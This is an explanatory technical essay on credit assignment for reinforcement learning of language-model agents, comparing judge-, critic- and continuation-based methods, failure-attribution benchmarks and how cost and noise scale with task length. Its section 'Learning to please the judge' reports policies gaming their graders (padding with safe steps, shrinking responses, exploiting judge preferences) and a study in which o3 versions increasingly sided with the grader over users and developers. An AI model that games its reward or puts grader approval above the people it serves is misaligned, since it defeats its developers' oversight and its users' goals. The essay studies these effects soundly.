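Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CriticSearch*, trained policies of 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer questions that need facts from several Wikipedia pages, with up to four searches per question. A frozen judge reads the whole attempt and the correct answer, then gives each search turn a label ℓₜ of 1 (good) or 0 (bad). The credit for a turn is

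Aₜ = 0.25 · ℓₜ / Σᵤ ℓᵤ + 0.75 · A_GRPO

where the sum runs over the attempt's turns. The approved turns therefore share a fixed bonus of 0.25, whether the attempt succeeded or failed.

In the earlier group of five attempts with two successes, GRPO gives every turn of the failed search an advantage of −0.82. If the judge approves only the turn with the good search, that turn gets −0.36 and the others get −0.61. The update still makes the good search less likely, but it reduces the probability of the wrong page choice more.

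The table shows the average share of exactly correct answers on four sets of questions.

| Policy size | No judge | Judge the size of the policy | 30-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 31.0% | 34.3% | 36.5% |
| 7 billion | 35.3% | 38.4% | 37.7% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a larger judge trains a better policy, but with the 7-billion-parameter policy this holds on only three of the four sets. On the fourth, accuracy was 47.2% with the smaller judge and 40.8% with the larger one, which made the larger judge's average lower overall. Some of the benefit of using a judge may come from more stable training, since training on outcomes alone collapsed after about 400 steps.

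They also compared judges with human labels on 20 attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgments matched the human labels about 80% of the time, and a 7-billion-parameter judge's matched them about as often as continuation estimates did. This does not show that the smaller judge and the continuations are equally accurate, because continuations measure how a search changes this policy's chance of success, while people may approve of a sensible search that changes it very little.

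### A judge that knows what the user wants

In *SWEET-RL*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained an evaluator instead of only prompting one. Their agent works with a simulated user for up to ten rounds to write a Python function. The user's first request leaves out important details, so the agent has to ask about them. Ten hidden tests check whether the function is correct.

The evaluator is a language model that reads the conversation and the reference code, which the policy never sees. It scores a turn of L tokens as

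A(turn) = (1/L) · Σⱼ log [ π_φ(yⱼ | history, reference) / π_ref(yⱼ | history, reference) ]

where π_φ is the evaluator, π_ref is its frozen starting version, and yⱼ is the turn's j-th token, with the turn's earlier tokens included in the history. Like iStar's PRM, the evaluator learns from pairs of attempts at the same task, by making the better attempt's total score higher. To train the policy, the team sampled 16 possible outputs for each turn, drew one from the higher-scoring half and one from the lower, and made the first more likely relative to the second.

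| Training method, 8-billion-parameter policy | Functions passing all tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22.4% |
| Preferences between whole attempts, no evaluator | 34.4% |
| SWEET-RL without the reference code | 31.2% |
| SWEET-RL with an ordinary numerical output layer | 36.2% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% |

Without the reference code, using the evaluator was worse than using none. When Zhou and colleagues gave the reference code to an untrained 8-billion-parameter judge and had it choose among possible turns, the agent improved only a little. They found that response length and formatting easily distracted this judge from whether a turn helped with the task.

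### Marking the wrong steps in a solution

For mathematics, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CAPO*, prompted judges of 70 and 72 billion parameters to list all the wrong steps in a solution in one pass. The prompt tells the judge to assess each step independently, so that a step is not wrong merely because it uses an earlier false result. The policies had between 1 and 7 billion parameters. Each token receives 2 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, minus 1 if the token belongs to a wrong step:

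| | Sound step | Wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong final answer | 0 | −1 |

The method then standardises these numbers over all tokens in the group. An error in a successful solution still gets more credit than a sound step in a failed one. Xie and colleagues chose these weights so that the final answer would count for more than the judge's assessment.

The judge writes four critiques of each solution and flags a step when enough of them mark it as wrong. Suppose each critique catches a real error 70% of the time and wrongly flags a sound step 10% of the time. If the critiques err independently, requiring all four to agree reduces false alarms to 0.01% of sound steps but catches only 24% of errors. Requiring at least two to agree catches 92% of errors but wrongly flags 5% of sound steps. Critiques from the same model probably share many mistakes, so voting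 will help less than this. In the experiments, requiring all four worked best for the two smallest policies, and requiring two worked best for the two larger ones.

With a 7-billion-parameter policy and the two-vote rule, CAPO averaged 34.8% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 31.2% for GRPO. When the same judge scored only whole answers, the result was 31.1%, which suggests that the step verdicts caused the gain. However, GRPO was a weak baseline, since it produced no measurable improvement over the policy's score of 31.3% before reinforcement learning.

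Giving the judge the correct answer helped little here, raising the mathematics average from 32.4% to 33.1% in a separate comparison. It added 1.8 points in CriticSearch and 9.2 in SWEET-RL. The gain in mathematics was probably smaller because a 72-billion-parameter judge can often check a line of algebra without being told the answer, whereas no judge can work out a user's unstated wishes from the conversation alone.

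### Letting the judge choose and outcomes decide

*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge a smaller role. Its method, PROVER, starts from a GRPO group of eight attempts, of which one to three succeeded. The judge reads the shortest successful attempt, searches the failed ones for a recurring difficulty, and picks a segment of the successful attempt, at most four turns long, that solved or avoided it.

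PROVER then restores the environment to its state just before the segment and runs eight continuations with the current policy. It does the same from the state just after the segment. The difference in success rates, Δ, estimates how much the segment helped. If Δ is positive, the method adds it to the GRPO credit of the tokens in the segment. Otherwise, it leaves their credit unchanged.

These are average scores on ALFWorld, WebShop and a set of search questions. Jung and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini as the judge for both PROVER and CriticSearch.

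| Method | 2-billion-parameter policy | 4-billion-parameter policy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1% | 60.1% |
| GRPO with as many extra attempts as PROVER | 53.6% | 59.8% |
| CriticSearch | 54.3% | 62.3% |
| PROVER | 59.4% | 64.4% |

The second row shows that extra sampling does not explain PROVER's gain. The reported spreads cover repeated evaluations rather than repeated training runs, so PROVER's two-point lead over CriticSearch with the larger policy is less certain than its five-point lead with the smaller one.

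Choosing a poor segment mostly wastes computation, but the segment can also receive undeserved credit, because PROVER keeps positive estimates and discards negative ones. For example, suppose a segment has no effect and the chance of success is 0.5 both before and after it. With eight continuations from each point, Δ is positive 40% of the time, and the average bonus is about 0.1 instead of zero. When the chance of success is higher or lower than 0.5, ties are more common and false positives are rarer. On the search questions, Δ was positive for 62.5% of the judge's segments, which is more than noise alone could produce, and for 19.5% of randomly chosen segments.

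### Turning a written critique into credit

*Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) describes RICOL, which uses the judge's words instead of a score. For each state in an attempt, the judge reads what happened from there to the end and writes advice, such as to pick up the green key before moving towards the grey box. The method adds this advice to the policy's prompt and computes

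β · log [ π(a | s, advice) / π(a | s) ]

This is the action's credit, apart from a term that is the same for every action in that state. The parameter β sets the credit's scale. The calculation resembles self-distillation, except that a separate model can write the feedback.

The paper proves that for any two policies there is some reward function under which this logarithm is proportional to the advantage. The proof places no condition on the advice, so the reward function need not be the one for the actual task. Experiments therefore have to show whether the credit is useful. In a corridor with a key at one end and a door at the other, where the true advantages are known, RICOL's estimates from about ten attempts were as accurate as ordinary averages from about 1,000. The judge's general knowledge about keys and doors probably helps a lot in such a simple world.

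### Can judges find the decisive error?

Failure-attribution benchmarks test whether a judge can name the step that caused an agent's attempt to fail, and sometimes the responsible agent in a team. The best-known benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 annotated failures of multi-agent systems, some generated by an algorithm and some built by hand, according to *DeFA* (2026). The table gives the share of failures in which the judge named exactly the annotated step. The first row comes from *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026), and the others come from *FALAT* (2026), whose method searches through the dependencies between steps.

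| Judge | Algorithm-generated systems | Hand-built systems |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's original results | 25.5% | 8.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 38.8% | 18.9% |
| FALAT | 46.0% | 29.1% |

In *AgenTracer* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 found the step in only 31.3% and 29.5% of the algorithm-generated cases, even though they were given the correct answer. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

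A judge with 30% accuracy could still be useful for training. Suppose it identifies the decisive turn in 30% of 20-turn failures and otherwise picks another turn at random. The decisive turn then receives blame about eight times as often as any other turn. Mistakes that follow a pattern are more dangerous than random ones, because more data reinforces them instead of averaging them out.

The annotations are uncertain too, especially for long attempts. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) had people mark the critical step in 486 failures. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.91 for customer-service tasks averaging 29 steps but 0.67 for programming tasks averaging 120 steps.

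Who&When Pro's developers inserted errors into successful attempts and kept only the attempts that then failed, so they knew the cause of each failure without relying on hindsight. This produced 12,326 failures, according to *ReCast* (2026). But an inserted error may stand out from the text around it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that predictors that never compare steps could match or beat GPT-4.1 on benchmarks with inserted errors. On a benchmark with both inserted and natural errors, a classifier that read one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 overall, doing better on inserted errors and worse on natural ones.

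Naagarajan and Streif question whether most failures have a decisive step. They replayed 596 failed customer-service attempts, looking for a database change after which the correct actions could no longer reach the goal. Only 66 attempts (11%) contained one. In most of the others, the agent gave up while success was still possible, and by convention the label marks the step where it gave up. Always naming the last step was therefore right 67% to 96% of the time on their data. On failures with a decisive step confirmed by replay, that rule did little better than chance.

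Looking for one decisive step is also too narrow for credit assignment. In the failed search, a good judge would blame both the wrong page and the wrong answer, in proportion to how much each lowered the chance of success.

### When the judge knows how the attempt ended

Hindsight helps a judge see which search result mattered, but it can also make a sound decision look like a mistake. The query from the first section brings good results half the time, with a 0.6 chance of success, and poor results half the time, with a 0.3 chance, so its value is 0.45. Suppose another query always leads to a 0.42 chance. A judge that reads the results might approve of the first query only when it brings good results, and of the second every time. The first query would then have an average label of 0.5, compared with 1 for the second, even though its value is higher.

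Changes in value are affected by the same luck, but from a starting chance of 0.4 they average +0.05 for the first query and +0.02 for the second, which ranks the queries correctly. Averaging good-or-bad labels ranks them in the wrong order because the labels discard the sizes of the gains and losses.

Information hidden from the policy can cause the same problem. Suppose a programming agent succeeds 80% of the time when it asks the user about a detail. When it guesses instead, it succeeds 90% of the time if the guess is right and 10% if it is wrong. If 60% of guesses are right, guessing succeeds 58% of the time overall. But a judge that reads the reference code would rank guessing above asking in the 60% of tasks where the guess is right. SWEET-RL's policy update uses only such rankings, so it could teach the agent to guess. The reference code helped greatly in SWEET-RL's experiments, which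 suggests that this effect was small compared with the value of knowing what the user wanted.

Hiding the outcome from the judge would remove the bias but also much of the evidence. A better remedy is to let the judge explain what went wrong, but to measure the step's effect over several possible continuations. PROVER does this only in part, because its second set of continuations starts after the environment has responded. In an unpredictable environment, a lucky response would therefore count in the segment's favour.

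People can have hindsight bias too, so a judge's agreement with human labels is not a good test for it. A more direct test would be to show the judge the same decision twice, once followed by a lucky response and once by an unlucky one, and check whether its verdict on the decision changes.

### Learning to please the judge

A policy can exploit a frozen judge, as it can a frozen PRM. When Xie and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong step from 1 to 5, their 1.5-billion-parameter policy wrote longer answers full of simple, correct steps. Its reward per token rose while its accuracy fell, and it averaged 26.2% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 30.2% with the smaller penalty. The judge may have assessed every step correctly, but the policy received more reward for safe steps than for attempts to solve the problem.

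When Zhou and colleagues stopped dividing the score SWEET-RL's evaluator gave each turn by the turn's length, the policy wrote shorter and shorter responses. Its success rate fell to 3.6%, compared with 22.4% before training.

*Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (Li, Ren and Yan, 2026) provides weaker evidence. Li and colleagues trained three agents to work in sequence on data-science tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Pro scoring every action from 0 to 10. The success rate rose from 50.0% to 66.7%, then fell to 58.3%. The judge gave higher scores on regression tasks than on classification tasks, and the late decline affected only classification. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents learned to exploit this preference. But the decline amounts to two fewer successes in 24 evaluation attempts, from a single training run. The agents also could not choose their tasks, so a bonus given equally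 to every action on a task adds noise, like a wrong baseline, without favouring any action.

Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested more directly whether training teaches a model to please its grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. The result is not specific to judges that assess steps, but it suggests that a policy can learn to pursue the grader's approval in general, not just exploit flaws it has already encountered.

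If a judge also reads the policy's visible reasoning, training the policy on the judge's verdicts can make that reasoning less informative about how the policy reaches its decisions.

### When the policy is better than its judge

Xie and colleagues defend CAPO partly by arguing that its judge is far more capable than the policy. Developers of the strongest models have no such judge, so they need to know whether a weaker judge can still help.

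There are reasons to think a judge can help train a policy that outperforms it. Checking a finished attempt against a known answer is often easier than producing the attempt, and CriticSearch improved its policies with judges no larger than the policies themselves. RICOL comes closest to testing whether a policy can overtake its judge. Its judge, GPT-4o mini, completed at most 40% of the tasks in each of four sets of grid-world instructions when it acted as the agent. The 3-billion-parameter policy it helped to train ended with a higher success rate on all four. However, the last stage of training used the environment's real rewards in place of the judge's advice, so the advice may not account for all of the improvement.

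Another RICOL experiment replaced the judge with artificial feedback that was wrong at a chosen rate. Training still worked when only 70% of the feedback was correct. But those errors were random, and a judge that has become less capable than the policy it assesses is more likely to repeat the same mistake, such as rejecting every use of a method it cannot evaluate.

A judge's size alone is a poor guide to whether it is good enough. In PROVER's experiments, the 4-billion-parameter policy averaged 62.8% with a 9-billion-parameter judge, 64.4% with GPT-5.4 mini and 62.4% with the full GPT-5.4. GPT-5's poor value estimates, described earlier, also suggest this.

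The harm an outclassed judge can do depends on its role. If its labels set the credit, its misunderstandings directly affect the update. In PROVER, the worst likely result is that its choices of segments become no better than random. When Jung and colleagues chose segments at random to test this case, the policy averaged 59.7%, close to the 60.1% it reached with GRPO alone.

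## What happens to cost and reliability as tasks lengthen

According to Zhang, researchers have tested step-level credit mostly on attempts of 5 to 30 turns, whereas agents that repair real software often take 50 to 100 turns or more. The extra compute grows in proportion to the attempt's length for some methods and with the square of its length for others, so a method that needs little extra compute on a short benchmark can become impractical on a long task.

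### Assessing one attempt of 64 turns

An attempt of 64 turns with 2,048 tokens each has 131,072 tokens, which is close to the length of the software-engineering attempts that Zhang cites. A critic, or a judge that reads the finished attempt once, processes those tokens one more time.

If a judge gives a verdict after every turn of a 64-turn attempt and rereads everything so far each time, it reads 1 + 2 + … + 64 = 2,080 turns, or 32.5 times the length of the attempt. Caching avoids this rereading because the server keeps the judge's internal results for text it has already processed.

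Caching helps much less with continuations, because the policy has to write new text each time. If the developer runs four continuations after every turn, and each lasts until turn 64, the continuations contain 4 × (63 + 62 + … + 0) = 8,064 turns, or 126 times as many as the attempt. The table gives the extra tokens as a multiple of the attempt's length.

| Method | 10 turns | 64 turns | 200 turns |
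|---|---|---|---|
| One reading by a critic or judge | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rereading after every turn, no caching | 5.5 | 32.5 | 100.5 |
| Four continuations after every turn | 18 | 126 | 398 |

By the rough count used earlier for GenAC, GRPO uses 10P operations per token on a policy with P parameters, and a critic of the same size adds 8P. A judge of that size adds 2P if it reads the attempt once. The four continuations add 252P, enough to train on about 25 more complete attempts. This count leaves out attention, which takes more computation per token as the preceding text gets longer.

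Continuations remain practical for long tasks if they start from only a few points. PROVER runs 16 continuations for each group of eight attempts. If they start halfway through an attempt on average, they require as much generation as eight complete attempts, regardless of task length.

Agent tasks also require restoring the environment before each continuation. According to Zhang, resetting a container, browser session or codebase takes seconds to minutes. Running four continuations after each of the first 63 turns of one attempt requires 252 resets, or 2.1 hours of machine time at 30 seconds each. Running them in parallel shortens the wait but not the machine time. Xi and colleagues' AgentPRM avoids these resets by learning from the difference between successive predictions, and Zhang reports that it needed an eighth as many samples as a PRM trained on continuations.

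A second model also takes up memory, but the memory for its parameters doesn't grow with task length. Standard mixed-precision training uses about 16 bytes per parameter for weights, gradients and optimizer state, so a 30-billion-parameter critic needs about 480 gigabytes, compared with about 60 gigabytes for a frozen judge of the same size.

### Learning from attempts that are out of date

The longer an attempt runs in asynchronous training, the more the policy changes between the attempt's first turn and the update that uses it. A judge that scores an attempt only after it ends adds its own running time to this delay.

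*Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the correction that old data need in theory. Each token's credit should have the weight

wₜ = Πᵢ≤ₜ π(yᵢ | sᵢ) / μ(yᵢ | sᵢ)

where μ is the older policy that wrote the attempt. GRPO uses only the last factor in this product. That corrects for the choice of the token, but not for how likely the current policy is to reach the point where the older one wrote it.

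The full product becomes very noisy in long attempts. Suppose the logarithm of each factor varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.01. A typical product is then off by a factor of 1.4 after 1,000 tokens and by a factor of 37 after 131,072. The paper therefore reduces the product's variance and adjusts the clipping limits to the length of the preceding text. The problem affects every method that learns from old attempts, with or without an auxiliary model.

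### Why equal credit gets noisier

Write uₜ for ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ), the direction that makes the action at step t more likely. With equal credit and no baseline, one attempt of H steps gives the gradient estimate

R · (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_H)

Each uₜ averages zero given the history before it, for the same reason that a baseline adds no bias. The terms are therefore uncorrelated, so the expected squared length of their sum equals the sum of their expected squared lengths. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares the sum to a random walk, whose typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps.

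Wei and colleagues show that the variance of the gradient estimate is at most C · H if the outcome lies between 0 and 1 and each term's expected squared length is at most C. If the true gradient does not shrink as tasks lengthen, increasing the batch size in proportion to H is enough to keep the estimated direction equally accurate.

*Agentic ESOpt* (2026) derives the same linear growth under its own assumptions and proposes avoiding it with a form of evolution strategies. This method randomly changes the policy's parameters once per attempt and compares the outcomes, so it has no sum over steps. *Agentic ESOpt* cautions that longer tasks can still be harder for the method because successes become rarer.

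In practice, the noise depends on more than length. Li and colleagues found that among attempts at the same problem, longer ones had smaller summed gradients, probably because tokens that the policy is sure of contribute very little. In Wei and colleagues' simulated pendulum task, length mattered more than the bound suggests. GRPO overtook heavily bootstrapped PPO at a batch of 256 when attempts had 25 actions, but needed a batch of 65,536, about 256 times as large, when they had 200.

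### Do 100 turns make the signal 100 times worse?

Zhang argues that with 100 turns and a reward of 1 or 0, the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times worse than with one turn, because giving every turn equal credit makes the gradient's total variance proportional to the number of turns. But that 100 is a ratio of variances. If noise means the standard deviation, as it usually does in a signal-to-noise ratio, the noise grows only tenfold.

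Even the tenfold figure assumes that the signal stays the same. The table compares 100 turns with one turn under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Signal divided by noise | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each turn's choice has its own parameters and the same effect on success as before | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| All turns share parameters, and the other 99 add only noise | 10 times lower | 100 times as many |
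| Each choice has its own parameters but a hundredth of the effect | 100 times lower | 10,000 times as many |
| All turns practise one skill, each with the same small effect as before | 10 times higher | A hundredth as many |

Real training probably falls somewhere between these cases, because a language model's turns share parameters and some involve the same skills. Zhang acknowledges later in the survey that the variance follows no universal rule based on length alone.

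Reliability can fall sharply as a task lengthens if every part must succeed. If an agent has to solve n sub-problems and solves each independently with probability p, its chance of success is pⁿ. With p = 0.95, it completes a task with 10 sub-problems about 60% of the time, but a task with 100 only about once in 169 attempts. With p = 0.9, it completes the 100-part task about once in 37,600 attempts.

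Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, work out how the signal-to-noise ratio changes in such tasks, apart from constant factors:

| Reward | Signal-to-noise ratio with n sub-problems |
|---|---|
| Final outcome only | p^(n/2) |
| Share of sub-problems solved, with equal credit for every turn | 1/√n |
| Each solved sub-problem credited to its own turn | Between 1/log n and √n |

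When each turn receives its own credit, the ratio can improve with length, because a longer attempt provides more separate learning signals. Fu and colleagues assign this credit without a learned value model. They extract the intermediate results from a reference solution and reward each part of an attempt for the new ones it reaches. Reaching the final answer counts as reaching all of them, so taking a shortcut doesn't reduce the total reward.

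Giving partial credit for each checkpoint reached provably leaves the best policy unchanged if some policy always reaches the answer. Without that condition, partial credit can favor a policy that never solves the task. On a task with ten checkpoints, the last being the answer, a policy that always reaches nine and never the answer earns 9, while one that solves the task half the time and otherwise reaches no checkpoints earns 5 on average.

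*From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) argues that the variance of the final return after a given action can grow exponentially with the number of steps. This can't happen when the return is either 0 or 1, because its variance is then at most 0.25, but the noise can still grow exponentially relative to the signal, as in the chain of sub-problems.

In the training runs reported in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026), fewer than 27% of attempts succeeded fully, and less than 20% of the gradient remained after positive and negative credits for similar actions cancelled. The paper concludes that the rest of the attempts gave no signal, but in group comparison a failed attempt still receives negative credit whenever another attempt in its group succeeds. Some of the cancellation is also correct, because credits for an action that doesn't affect the outcome should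 cancel completely.

If task length makes credit assignment harder, one remedy is to shorten the sequence of decisions that shares a reward. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) argues for this in teams of agents, where assigning credit to a single role or message leaves fewer decisions to tell apart. The argument is heuristic, and the approach still needs a way to determine the credit for each role or message.

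### The optimal token baseline

Li and colleagues reduce the noise without a critic or extra attempts. Their starting point is that attempts in the same group are not equally noisy. If an attempt's summed gradient S is long, its credit moves the parameters a long way, so the baseline should fit that attempt's outcome more closely. The best single baseline b minimises

E[ (R − b)² · ‖S‖² ]

and setting the derivative to zero gives

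b = E[ R · ‖S‖² ] / E[ ‖S‖² ]

This is the average outcome weighted by squared gradient length, which Li and colleagues call energy. The result is decades old. Their addition is a separate baseline for each token position, using only the energy that an attempt has built up so far:

bₜ = E[ R · Wₜ ] / E[ Wₜ ], where Wₜ = ‖u₁‖² + … + ‖uₜ‖²

Suppose two of five attempts succeed, and at some position each success has accumulated an energy of 10 and each failure 30. The ordinary baseline is 2/5 = 0.4, and the energy-weighted baseline is 20/110 = 0.18. With the weighted baseline, successes get a credit of +0.82 and failures get −0.18, so the attempts with the most energy get the credits closest to zero. This reduces the energy-weighted sum of squared credits from 21.6 to 16.4.

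Measuring the true gradient for every token would take a separate backward pass each time. Li and colleagues instead use the gradient with respect to the scores in the model's output layer, whose squared length depends only on the token probabilities:

ŵₜ = 1 − 2π(yₜ) + Σᵥ π(v)²

The sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, writing the likely one adds 0.02 to the energy and writing the unlikely one adds 1.62.

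They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems and a 7-billion-parameter policy that could also run Python code. These are the best scores each method reached during training:

| Method | AIME 2025, text only | AIME 2025, with code | AIME 2024, with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 25.3% | 18.5% | 27.6% |
| Best single baseline | 30.1% | 21.2% | 30.6% |
| Optimal token baseline | 30.3% | 28.1% | 41.5% |

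Training stayed stable with the token baseline, while the other baselines eventually led to a sudden surge in the gradient and a collapse in accuracy. The token baseline performed as well with groups of four attempts as with groups of 32, and the smaller groups used 66% to 68% fewer tokens.

"Optimal" here means optimal for a simplified objective, because minimising the gradient's exact variance would take too much computation. In practice, the group's average also includes the attempt that receives the credit. With GRPO's mean, this only rescales the update, but here the weights depend on the tokens in that attempt, so a small bias remains. The bias is larger in small groups, such as groups of four.

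The method also cannot distinguish good steps from bad ones. Every bₜ lies between 0 and 1, so the good search in a failed attempt still gets negative credit. The longest tests allowed 16,000 tokens or 10 turns, well short of the 64-turn attempt above.

### What a transcript can prove about a step

Averaging reduces noise, but some questions about a step can't be answered from any amount of recorded text. Zhang shows that a step's effect can be identified by comparing two actions from the same restored state, using the same method to continue after each, while the text alone may not be enough to tell even whether the step helped or hurt.

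For example, suppose a server tosses a fair coin before the agent's turn and never reveals the result. The agent chooses tool A, which works half the time. Tool B would have worked every time after heads and never after tails.

| Coin | Success with A | Success with B | Effect of choosing A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Tails | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |

Both versions of the server produce the same transcripts when the agent uses A, including the same mix of successes and failures. A judge reading such a transcript, no matter how capable, can only guess whether A helped or hurt. Restoring the server with its coin and running each tool several times would show which.

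But training needs only the average effect, not the effect for each coin, because the policy can't observe the coin either. Here the average is zero. Many attempts that reach the same text can provide this average, if the policy sometimes uses each tool and its choice does not depend on the coin.

The second condition fails when the agent saw something the log leaves out. If the agent saw the coin and used B only after tails, the log would show B failing every time and A succeeding half the time, although the two tools are equally good on average.

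Zhang accordingly ranks evidence about credit in four tiers, from strongest to weakest: tests from a restored state, comparisons of logged attempts under conditions like those just given, a model's account of what would have happened otherwise, and predictions and proxy scores. Even restarting from plain text may not reproduce the state inside the policy's decoder, so Zhang recommends repeating identical restarts to measure how much their results vary.

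Longer tasks make these conditions harder to meet, because more of the environment may have changed without appearing in the transcript.

### The argument that auxiliary models limit scaling

The argument has four premises: auxiliary models cost too much, small ones fail, they fall behind the policy, and their errors grow with length.

How fast the compute for credit assignment grows with task length depends on the method. A critic or judge that reads each attempt once adds a fixed share of the compute, whatever the length. Compute grows with the square of the length when the developer samples continuations from frequent points in an attempt, which requires no auxiliary model, or uses a judge that rereads text without caching. Longer attempts also take more compute to generate, so a critic that lets the developer use fewer of them becomes more valuable. Wei and colleagues found such savings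 with small batches but not with large ones.

Small critics sometimes fail, as the 1.7-billion-parameter critic did with a 14-billion-parameter policy. But this limits scaling only if large enough critics need too much compute, and Z.ai used a critic to train its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.2. Two 1.7-billion-parameter critics also worked when used together, so a critic's failure may be due as much to the training method as to its size.

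Frozen judges and process reward models are the most likely to fall behind the policy, since a critic can keep up if developers update it often enough. This concern is strongest when the policy is more capable than any available judge and nobody can check the outcome of its work.

There is some direct evidence that critics' errors grow with task length. In the FrozenLake test, for example, a critic became less accurate as the maze grew. Errors also do more harm when an algorithm bootstraps through thousands of tokens. But a critic that works on turns makes 64 predictions in the long attempt instead of 131,072, and a critic used only as a baseline adds noise without bias. The noise from assigning equal credit also grows with length, so the comparison depends on whether that noise grows faster than the critic's errors. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, critics generally kept their lead up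 to larger batch sizes as tasks got longer.

Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would also require that methods without auxiliary models do better on the same long tasks. They may not, because equal credit gets noisier and continuations take more compute as tasks lengthen, and states recur less often in open-ended work.

The April 2026 version of Zhang's survey stated that the need for an auxiliary model directly affects scalability, and gave this claim its highest rating, "strong empirical". The later version, which covers papers up to the end of July 2026, calls the comparison descriptive and finds that papers measured the extra cost unevenly. The change is justified, because a list of which methods need a second model describes their design and does not measure how they scale. The April table also listed iStar as needing no auxiliary model, although iStar trains a separate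 PRM.

### How well the experiments cover long tasks

For the later version, Zhang checked what 42 papers on credit assignment for language models reported:

| What the paper reported | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty from repeated training runs | 10 |
| Uncertainty from repeated evaluations only | 7 |
| Another measure of uncertainty, or an unclear one | 4 |
| No uncertainty | 21 |

Only 19 of the 42 papers fully matched the model, data and budget across the methods they compared. Half gave a figure for the overhead of their credit method, and two more gave an indirect figure. But 39 included an experiment meant to isolate the method's effect. The later audit replaces an informal count in the April version, which was much less favorable and found that only 2 of 41 papers reported any uncertainty.

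Repeated evaluations of one trained model show how much its test score varies, but not whether a second training run would reach a similar score. If two methods' scores each have a standard deviation of 4 points across training runs, the difference between single runs of the two has a standard deviation of 5.7 points, larger than many reported gains. Recent papers still repeat only the evaluation. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* trained one model of each size and evaluated it with three seeds, and Du and colleagues also computed their spreads from three evaluations of a fixed checkpoint.

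Both papers used ALFWorld and WebShop, which are short by the standards of real work. The first capped attempts at 50 and 15 steps. Zhang gives these typical lengths:

| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld and WebShop | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| WebArena (websites) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| SWE-bench (software repair) | 20–100+ | 100,000–500,000+ |
| OSWorld (desktop software) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

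There is a little evidence that finer credit assignment helps more on longer tasks. In the April version, Zhang compared gains over GRPO and found an average of 8.5 points on agent tasks and 6.0 on reasoning. The agent average comes from five results, three of them from GiGPO, and the papers used different models and benchmarks. Wei and colleagues controlled for these differences when they compared GRPO and PPO in a computer terminal. They allowed up to 64 turns but capped the context at 65,536 tokens, half the length of the attempt in the cost example.
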